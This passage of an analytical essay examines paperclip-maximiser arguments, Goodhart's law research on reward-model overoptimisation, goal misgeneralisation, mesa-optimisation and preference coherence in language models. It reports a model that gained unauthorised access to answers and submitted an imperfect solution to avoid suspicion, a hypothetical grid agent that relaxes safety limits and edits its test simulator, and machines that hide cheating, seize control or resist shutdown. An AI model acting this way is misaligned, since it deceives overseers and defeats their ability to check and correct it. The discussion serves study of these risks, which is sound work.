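Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion when they let the environment alter their agents' code. Under certain simplifying conditions, an ideal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent that wants only to preserve its own code, because it can give itself a perfect reward as long as nobody changes its code. Cohen and Hutter add that the machine could always use more energy to reduce the remaining risk to its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. If it were powerful enough, it might leave people without the energy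 they need to survive.

How much the machine would risk for this security depends on its patience. Suppose a perfect reading is worth 1 a year, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone will reset the counter for good. If the machine does nothing, its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.99γ). It could instead try to seize permanent control, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

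| γ per year | Value of doing nothing | Value of permanent control | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 9% |

An impatient machine would rarely take the gamble, but a very patient one might take it even if success was unlikely. Before it was strong enough to try, it would have reason to keep making paperclips so that its owners didn't investigate. Current models can hide cheating in a limited way. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

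A machine that openly stopped work would be less dangerous, but its owners would probably make the counter harder to edit and try again. If cheating became harder than making paperclips, the Lebowski theorem would no longer be a reason to expect the machine to stop.

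## What does Goodhart's law predict for stronger optimisers?

Goodhart's law is that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. For example, if the builders of a factory computer judge it by the weight of wire the factory uses, it may fail them by using up wire, without tampering with its counter. Many people infer from the law that the damage will grow as optimisers get stronger.

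The economist Charles Goodhart stated the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. As Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, report it, a statistical pattern is likely to break down when people start using it to control something. This doesn't explain why the pattern breaks down, or whether people end up worse off than if they had never used the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms:

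- **Regressional:** choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. The press design that wins a trial was probably lucky as well as good.
- **Extremal:** very high scores come from conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in a storm stronger than its makers allowed for, so it stops being a good guide to damage.
- **Causal:** acting on the measure, or on something connected to it, breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks doesn't teach them anything.
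- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims exploits the measure. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

### The best of a million designs

The regressional kind is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the factory's owners choose a press design by giving each candidate a short trial. Let V be how much better than average a design really is, and X the error in its trial, so its score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

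If a design scores u, then V and X must add up to u. They have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half:

E[V | U = u] = u/2

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, so the best of 100 designs will score about 3.5 and have a V of about 1.8.

| Designs tested | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected V | Expected V if trials had no error |
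|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

If owners test a million designs, the winning score will overstate the press's quality by 3.4 points, compared with 1.8 if they test 100. But testing a million also gets them a much better press. In this case, stronger optimisation makes the proxy more misleading but still serves the purpose better.

### When errors can be enormous

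The result depends on how often very large errors occur. They are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one, where the probability of exceeding a given value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as that value increases.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a heavy-tailed error can eliminate the benefit of selection. For example, suppose the error X is always at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds any larger number x is 1/x². To score more than 100, an average design needs an error above 100, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A design with a V of 1 needs an error above 99, which has a probability of 1 in 9,801. The better design is only 2 per cent more likely to reach the score, so the owners learn almost nothing about V when a design reaches it. With normal errors, the better design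 would be more than 10⁴³ times as likely to reach it.

| Minimum score | Expected V with normal errors | Expected V with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a little selection helps, but very strong selection is hardly better than picking a design at random. Kwa and colleagues proved that, as selection gets stronger, expected V returns to its average whenever V and X are independent and the tail of X is heavy enough compared with that of V. They also proved that expected V grows without limit if the tail of X is light enough and there is no limit to how good an option can be. The word "catastrophic" may mislead here, because in this model the owners lose only what they had gained by selecting.

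The result also means that a common safeguard can fail. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hoping to keep it in situations where the proxy is reliable. But if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model could behave as before almost all the time and very occasionally produce an answer with an enormous reward. Its average reward would be high and its penalty tiny, but it would be no more useful than before.

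Developers could prevent this by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce its own error. For instance, a share-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to stop a huge loss from getting larger.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though the search couldn't cover every possible text. Light tails would be reassuring if errors were independent of quality. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post with an earlier version of the result, found this assumption implausible. People worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy may behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

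Even light-tailed errors can undermine selection if they depend on an option's quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the measure is exact for very good and very bad options but erratic for middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling options with errors that happen to raise their scores, so stricter selection stops finding the excellent ones.

### Measuring the rise and fall

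Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimises a learned proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the small reward models and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved.

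They tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases the true score rose and then fell, and these curves fitted it well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the true score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. α and β depend on the reward model. α reflects how fast the score rises at first, and β reflects how fast overoptimisation reduces the gain.

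With invented values of 2 for α and 0.5 for β, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. It returns to zero at d = 4, so if the curve held that far, the best of 24 million answers would be no better than the model's first. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve using up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The press example can't explain the fall, because with independent normal errors a higher score always means a higher expected V. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. A language model optimised against that reward model will eventually write answers that are far too long.

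More feedback and larger reward models reduced the problem. Larger language models didn't make it worse, which is surprising if we expect stronger optimisers to exploit a proxy more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from where they started, with nearly the same gap between proxy and true scores. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warned that the curves might not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

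The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

### How much feedback supports how much optimisation?

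In 2022 it was unclear exactly how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for an idealised case in which the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed:

Gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between answers in the feedback, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

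If K is the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets, the system could gain more by optimising harder. Once K exceeds the other quantity, the feedback contains too little information to support further gain, and a system that keeps optimising harder risks exploiting errors in the proxy. Developers should therefore let K grow roughly in line with the logarithm of M.

Because of the logarithm, the limit grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is not too small, doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

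Aouad and colleagues tested this using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score that each proxy could produce rose in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted about as well, but M and its square root fitted much worse.

This work makes Goodhart's law more precise by attributing the danger to optimising a proxy harder than the information in it justifies. A very strong optimiser with an informative proxy may therefore be safer than a weaker one with a poor proxy.

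### Why a good direction can turn bad

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as an agent optimises a proxy. Everything the agent could do is represented as a point inside a shape with flat walls. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in which they increase fastest. If these directions are close, moving in the proxy's direction also improves the true reward until the agent hits a wall. The agent then has to move along the wall, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

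Suppose the factory computer has 15 hours of machine time to divide between speed and quality. Each unit of speed takes 1.5 hours, and each unit of quality takes 1 hour. The owners value both equally, so the true reward is speed plus quality, but the computer's score counts speed double.

| | Speed | Quality | Computer's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine time runs out | 7.5 | 3.75 | 18.75 | 11.25 |
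| Highest possible score | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The computer can increase both its points and its quality until the machine time runs out. After that, although its goal and honesty haven't changed, it can gain another 1.25 points only by giving up all its quality, which makes the owners worse off.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in small simulated worlds, including grids and branching paths, using proxies made by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments, but often the agent could optimise the proxy fully without any fall. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real systems.

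Karwowski and colleagues also devised a rule for stopping early. To use it, designers need a trustworthy upper limit on the angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's, but they don't need to know the true reward itself. They stop as soon as the next step might reduce the true reward. The researchers proved that this prevents the true reward from falling, though designers may miss some steps that would have helped.

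### From disappointing to catastrophic

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimising a proxy would be disastrous, rather than cause a minor flaw such as overlong answers. They consider agents that judge only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. One of their examples is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and gets a better score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them. It also modifies the simulator used to test it so that it passes the tests.

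An agent that knows nothing is fairly safe because it can't achieve much. An untrained robot, for example, falls over. A superintelligent robot that optimises an arbitrary goal is dangerous because it can rearrange the world to suit that goal.

Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a proxy must contain a great deal of information about what its designers want before a highly capable agent can safely optimise it. The minimum, in bits, is:

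D / a

D is larger when the designers demand a much better result than optimising an arbitrary goal would give them. The other quantity, a, is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. We use the value for the outcome that is easiest to bring about. If most outcomes are out of reach in any given environment, the proxy has to rank very many of them correctly for the agent to find a good one it can reach.

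Suppose outcomes are worth at most 1, the designers need at least 0.5, and an arbitrary goal would yield about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. If a is one in 10¹⁸, it needs about 290 petabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be too large to meet in practice, because an outcome in their model is a whole history of observations, and any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable.

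Their theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. But someone who likes a world with 1,000 paperclips and healthy workers will probably like one with 1,001 paperclips and the same workers. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement could still be huge, but this argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. If a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in a broad group, such as "the factory runs and nobody gets hurt", then a would be close to 1 and the minimum would be only a few bits.

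A further theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, supports moderate optimisation. Optimising even a proxy with very little information can give better results than not optimising, if the agent stays close enough to its default behaviour and some of its default options are better than others.

### Does the law imply extinction?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimisation, because developers can't specify exactly what they want and training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies what they specify. Recent mathematical results by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and others suggest that the outcome depends on whether the resulting error has a heavier tail than the true goal. Optimisation keeps helping if the tail is light, but may become useless or harmful if it is heavy. Since nobody can measure the tail, Maier and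 colleagues consider the harmful case a "plausible default". They add that capable systems will tend to resist correction, eventually leading to a loss of control.

The premises about imperfect goals and training are hard to dispute. But being unable to measure a tail is not evidence that it is heavy, and the results in small simulated worlds don't suggest that harm is the normal outcome. Imperfect training can also limit the damage. For example, one of the remedies Maier and colleagues propose is deliberately stopping early, which they also count as a kind of training error.

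Their proposal is also hard to apply because, by their own account, developers can't know in advance where optimisation turns harmful, so they can't know where to set the limit. In the experiments with reward models, researchers did predict the turning point, but only because they had a true score to check against. No such score exists for a system whose purpose is to serve people well in general. The best case for a limit is therefore precautionary. If a mistake would be irreversible, it may be worth giving up some benefits to leave a wide margin.

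*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) discusses the claim that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but takes no position on whether it is true. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of forum posts, distinguishes this weak version of the claim from a quantitative one, which would state how much optimisation is dangerous for a goal specified with a given accuracy.

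Someone can accept the weak version and still think AI poses no risk of extinction, because machines may never reach the extreme. Suppose optimising a rough description of human welfare becomes deadly at 100 units of optimisation, a careful one at a million, and no machine will ever exceed 10,000. The weak version is true of both descriptions, but the careful one is safe in practice. It would also matter how long before disaster things start to go wrong, since people might use the warning to improve the description and try again.

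The proofs about tails describe what happens as optimisation grows without limit, so they are closer to the weak version. Gao and colleagues' curves are quantitative, but they concern the quality of a chatbot's answers. No result connects the proofs and the curves well enough to estimate how capable a paperclip maximiser would have to be to become deadly.

### Are proxies the real trouble?

People often use proxies without disaster. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) examines what has to be true for a proxy to do harm, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, people value several features of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the features. If the optimiser reaches the best possible score, every feature the proxy leaves out must be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimiser could raise the score by taking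 resources away from that feature.

This doesn't always leave people worse off. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness and beauty but measure only happiness. The available resources allow any combination for which:

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

Maximising happiness leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. For people who started with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. For people who started with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25, even though they lose everything beautiful. Maximising the true measure could have brought either group's total to about 6.6.

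Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition under which overoptimisation does unlimited damage, but it assumes there is no limit to how bad things can get. Neth finds this assumption implausible and suggests a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if the world already contains some of a feature that the proxy ignores, and losing all of it would make things worse than they are now, whatever people gained in return. Optimising the proxy as far as possible is then worse than doing nothing.

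Human survival seems to meet this condition if the proxy counts only paperclips. But the condition isn't enough unless resources are scarce and the optimiser is powerful enough to use them all. Neth accepts that proxies can be useful if people don't optimise too hard, and notes that the result concerns the long run and has no timetable.

People can't realistically abandon proxies because, according to Neth, any utility function simple enough to write down leaves out some of what they value. The most practical remedy is "chill optimization", Neth's term for optimising a proxy until things get worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. People would have to notice the decline in time and be able to switch the machine off, but a paperclip maximiser that protects its goal would resist being switched off.

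### The designers' purpose and the agent's own

Goodhart's law applies only when a proxy stands in for another purpose. The factory's owners use the weight of wire as a proxy for useful paperclips, but for a computer whose final goal is to use wire, the weight isn't a proxy. As such a computer becomes more capable, the owners get less of what they wanted, but the computer's purpose doesn't change.

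Goodhart's law is therefore most dangerous for designers when a machine keeps the proxy they gave it as its goal. If its goal drifted, the machine might stop pursuing the proxy before reaching the extremes at which the proxy fails.

An agent also relies on imperfect measures of its own goal. A true paperclip maximiser can't see how many paperclips a plan will produce, so it has to choose by estimates, and the plan with the highest estimate will usually disappoint it. But it can allow for this. In the press example, it would halve every score before relying on it. If some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction can change its choice:

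| Plan | Estimated benefit | Variance of true benefits | Variance of error | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 |

Plan A looks better, but the maximiser should choose B. Likewise, if it knew that its errors had the heavy tail described earlier, it would trust a score of 100 less than a score of 3. An agent that misjudged its errors would make fewer paperclips than it could have, but it would still be trying to make paperclips.

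The same is true of its heuristics, provided it can check them against its goal. A maximiser that buys wire out of habit can drop the habit when it stops helping, as long as it still has a separate representation of what the wire is for. Goodhart's law threatens the maximiser's own purpose only if it has lost that representation, or never had it, so that nothing inside it distinguishes buying wire from succeeding.

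A machine that trains a successor, as in Salib's argument, faces the same problem as its own designers. If it rewards the successor for the number of paperclips counted in a test factory, the successor may pursue high counts in test factories, and optimise those counts much harder than its maker could.

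## Do trained systems have goals, or only habits that once served one?

An optimiser can check its habits against its goal only if it has a goal. In most versions of the paperclip story, programmers write the goal into the machine. Developers of modern AI systems instead train them, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. If developers rewarded a factory computer for making paperclips, they might get a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, one with a different goal, or one with thousands of useful habits and no goal.

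### What evolution selected for and what people want

People often use human evolution to predict what training will produce, because it made highly intelligent agents by selecting for whatever helped organisms pass on their genes. Tegmark treats reproduction as the goal evolution optimised us for, though evolution doesn't literally want anything.

Working out which action would leave the most descendants would take our brains too much computation, so evolution gave us what Tegmark calls a "hodgepodge of heuristic hacks" that worked fairly well where our ancestors lived. A taste for sweet food helped keep them from starving, and now contributes to diabetes. People want sex, but very few are eager to become sperm or egg donors, even though donating would be a highly efficient way to reproduce.

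People now understand why they evolved desires for sex and sweet food, yet they still use contraceptives and drink diet soda. Tegmark infers that an AI might treat its own goal the same way. As it learns about the world, it will also learn about itself, and once it understands the goal people gave it, it may find that goal as banal as we find compulsive reproduction.

Contraception shows that evolution failed to give people the goal of spreading their genes, not that people lost this goal as they became more capable. People wanted sex and sweet food long before anyone knew about genes, and they still want them. Many also want children, but wanting to raise a child is different from wanting as many copies of one's genes as possible.

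Tegmark's explanation is that people feel loyal only to their emotional preferences, not to the genetic goal behind them. If so, understanding helped them get what they already wanted, such as sex without pregnancy and sweetness without calories, which is what we would expect from the usual argument for goal preservation.

The example is still a warning to designers who train a machine, because the standard they train it by may never become its goal. It is less relevant when programmers write the machine's utility function, because the machine then has the goal they gave it.

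Tegmark also points out that people often change their goals as they grow up, and suggests that more intelligent people may do so more readily. This is better evidence, because it concerns goals that people really had. But it is hard to know which of those goals were final. A child who wants to be an astronaut and becomes a surgeon may have wanted admiration all along. Growing up also changes the brain directly, so not every change of goal results from learning.

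### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by a standard represented inside it. Behaviour alone can't prove that a system is an optimiser, because the definition depends on how the system works internally. Training is itself an optimiser, and it may produce a second one, which they call a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". They compare plants to systems that only follow heuristics, and humans to mesa-optimisers, though they don't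 expect the analogy with evolution to survive close scrutiny.

A mesa-optimiser can learn a different goal from the one used in training. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. Seeking doors and seeking red things then earn the same reward. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may head for the furniture.

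Whether training produces habits or a search for good plans depends partly on the task. A few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but no manageable list of rules covers every position in chess. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Let P be the total effort that goes into training, and N the number of different situations the system will face, each requiring different behaviour. Let x be the amount of searching the system can do for itself in each situation, and f(x) the training effort needed to give it that ability. The optimisation that each situation receives is:

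(P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term is preparation, which training has to spread across all the situations. The second is the system's own search, which it can devote entirely to the situation it is in. Suppose P is 100 and each unit of search ability costs 10, so that x can be at most 10:

| Different situations | Optimisation per situation with habits only | Optimisation per situation with search only |
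|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |

A factory computer does better with habits if it handles five kinds of problem, and with search if it handles a hundred. A penalty for slow answers also favours habits, because training has worked them out in advance. A preference for short programs favours search, because a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one.

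This gives us some reason to expect systems that handle varied work to pursue goals, but it doesn't show that they will pursue the goal their designers intended.

### Keys, chests and coins

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simple video games. In one, an agent explores a maze containing keys and locked chests. Each chest uses up one key, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

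The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It had apparently come to treat an instrumental goal as a final one. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a sharper contrast:

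| Maze | Keys that can open a chest | Effect of valuing keys for their own sake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | The agent collects keys a little too early but still opens chests |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | The agent makes long detours for seven useless keys |

A designer who saw only the first kind of maze would have little chance of noticing the problem.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from ordinary incompetence by asking whether an agent's path is better explained by a goal it is heading for or by its being a "device" with a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. They calculated the probability of each explanation for simulated paths through a simple grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be was almost certainly goal-directed. A path that wandered randomly after a change in the starting point had only a 7 per cent chance of being goal-directed.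 The calculation soon becomes impractical in more complicated environments.

Another of their games shows how hard it can be to identify a learned goal. In CoinRun, the agent had to reach a coin, which in training was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It might have learned to run right, or to reach the wall. To find out which, the researchers let it pass through the wall, and it kept running in all 114 cases where it got that far.

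This kind of agent has one component that chooses actions and another, the "critic", that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so it seemed to have learned that the wall mattered, while the other component had learned to run right. Neither had learned that the coin mattered. It would be misleading to say the whole agent had one clear goal, and Langosco and colleagues note that their experiments don't demonstrate learned optimisation.

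### Does broader training solve the problem?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such mistakes become fewer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He points out that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. A language model has learned from text on almost every subject and can easily explain why a player in the keys game shouldn't ignore the chests. When Thorstad suggested ignoring the chests, GPT-4o rejected the strategy as inefficient.

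The CoinRun experiments partly support him. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

But variety helps only if it separates the intended goal from the alternatives. CoinRun's training levels varied in many ways, so the agent learned to deal with new obstacles. The coin was always in the same place, however, so the agent didn't learn to value it. Designers therefore need to know, or guess correctly, which features to vary.

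GPT-4o's answer is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that the model understands the game but not what the model would pursue. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) add in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that better understanding can make the problem worse. If a system plans towards the wrong goal, better predictions let it pursue that goal more competently.

Thorstad accepts that goals will sometimes misgeneralise, but doubts that they will do so badly enough to make a machine willing to disempower humanity. A machine that slightly overvalues people's drinking green tea, for example, has the wrong goal but isn't much of a threat. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of catastrophe, but it is weaker support for the idea that a trained machine will have exactly the goal its designers intended.

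### The goblins

Large language models can also learn odd habits and carry them into new situations. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which OpenAI had trained its models to write playfully. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found that the reward meant to encourage the personality also favoured creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

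The developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. According to OpenAI, the model used the words more often because they had earned rewards, and some of its answers then became training examples, which made the words more common still.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to discourage these mentions.

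The episode was harmless, but it weakens Thorstad's suggestion that this kind of problem mainly affects simple systems. It also shows that a habit can outlast its purpose. Talking about goblins once helped a model sound playful, and later models still talked about them when nobody had asked for playfulness.

OpenAI describes only a verbal habit in GPT-5.5, which is not enough to conclude that the model had the goal of spreading mentions of goblins. A system with that goal might have tried to get round the instruction, or persuaded users to write about goblins too. Training can pass a habit from one model to the next without any model trying to preserve it.

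### When a bundle of habits examines itself

Suppose training gives the factory computer four habits, with no single goal behind them. It orders wire before stocks run low, keeps the presses busy, answers customers politely, and stops a press when somebody reaches into it. The computer then becomes capable enough to examine and change these habits.

A trained system might leave its habits as they are. If two habits conflict, it could follow whichever is stronger at the time, or add a rule that protecting people's hands comes before following orders. People live with many unconnected preferences, and few feel a need to derive their tastes in food from one principle.

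The computer might instead look for a simpler goal that makes sense of its habits. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematisation, which he defines in his forum essay *Value systematization* as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, then come to care mainly about maximising welfare.

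Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and "conservatism", which means keeping existing values and goals. The factory computer could choose among several simpler goals:

| Possible goal | What happens to the four habits |
|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | It keeps ordering wire and running the presses, but protects hands and pleases customers only when this raises output |
| Control as many resources as possible | It keeps any habit that brings in resources |
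| Run the factory as its owners would wish | It keeps all four |

The first two goals are easier to state, but adopting either would mean abandoning more of what the computer did before. Its past behaviour doesn't determine which goal it should adopt. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for a capable AI to acquire a broad and dangerous goal. For example, an AI that started out valuing curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might come to value power over the world.

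However, he gives reasons to doubt that the process would end in something as extreme as a paperclip maximiser. The earlier system would find such a goal alien and hesitate to adopt it. Artificial networks have fewer limits on size and data than human brains, so they may have less need to simplify their values. Even a superintelligence would think in terms of large-scale things as well as particles, so "human flourishing" might not be much more complicated for it than a particular molecular shape.

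The first of these reasons is the argument for goal preservation, applied to a collection of values, and it has the same limits.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretisation. Suppose an AI values resources in general and then trains for a long time in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn it just as much reward. If the narrower value is simpler, training may eventually remove the broader one.

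The third possibility is that the computer never settles on anything. It might resolve each conflict as it arises, and each decision might change how it resolves the next. Humans may be like this, and Häggström considered the "messy case of human motivations" as one of the challenges to Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory. But we can't rewrite our own brains, so we are weak evidence of what a machine that could rewrite itself would do.

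We can't use the usual argument for goal preservation to predict which of the three outcomes to expect, because it applies to a machine with a utility function, and a bundle of habits may not amount to a utility function. If the factory computer settled on maximising paperclips, it would be acquiring a final goal for the first time, and the argument would apply from then on.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

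Preferences can form a utility function only if they are reasonably consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent the preferences of 23 language models were, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, swapping the order of the options so that a model that always chose the first would count as indifferent.

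One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, as when a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

The researchers then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. So their preferences predicted many of these answers, but far from all.

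Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models tended to dislike the more drastic reversals more strongly. This looks like goal preservation, but the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. A model might also rank these futures low because it learned from the writing of people, who dislike the idea of losing their values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data explains why they also found that larger models' preferences resemble one another.

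One result fits less well with the idea of a stable goal. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or another sum later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and this kind of curve fitted larger models better. Preferences like these can reverse over time. Suppose the value of a sum t months away is:

value = sum / (1 + 0.5t)

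| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,200 one month later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now | 1,000 | 800 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 in 12 months | 143 | 160 | $1,200 |

An agent with these preferences would plan to wait for the $1,200 and then change its mind when the year was up, even if its answers on any one day were consistent and contained no cycles.

### Are more capable models a hot mess?

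Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the factory's owners want 100 boxes of paperclips a day. If a machine packs 90 every day, its error is all bias. Another machine alternates between 80 and 120, which averages 100, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so the first machine scores 0 and the second scores 1.

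They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions usually require more reasoning. But even on the same science question or programming task, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally successful.

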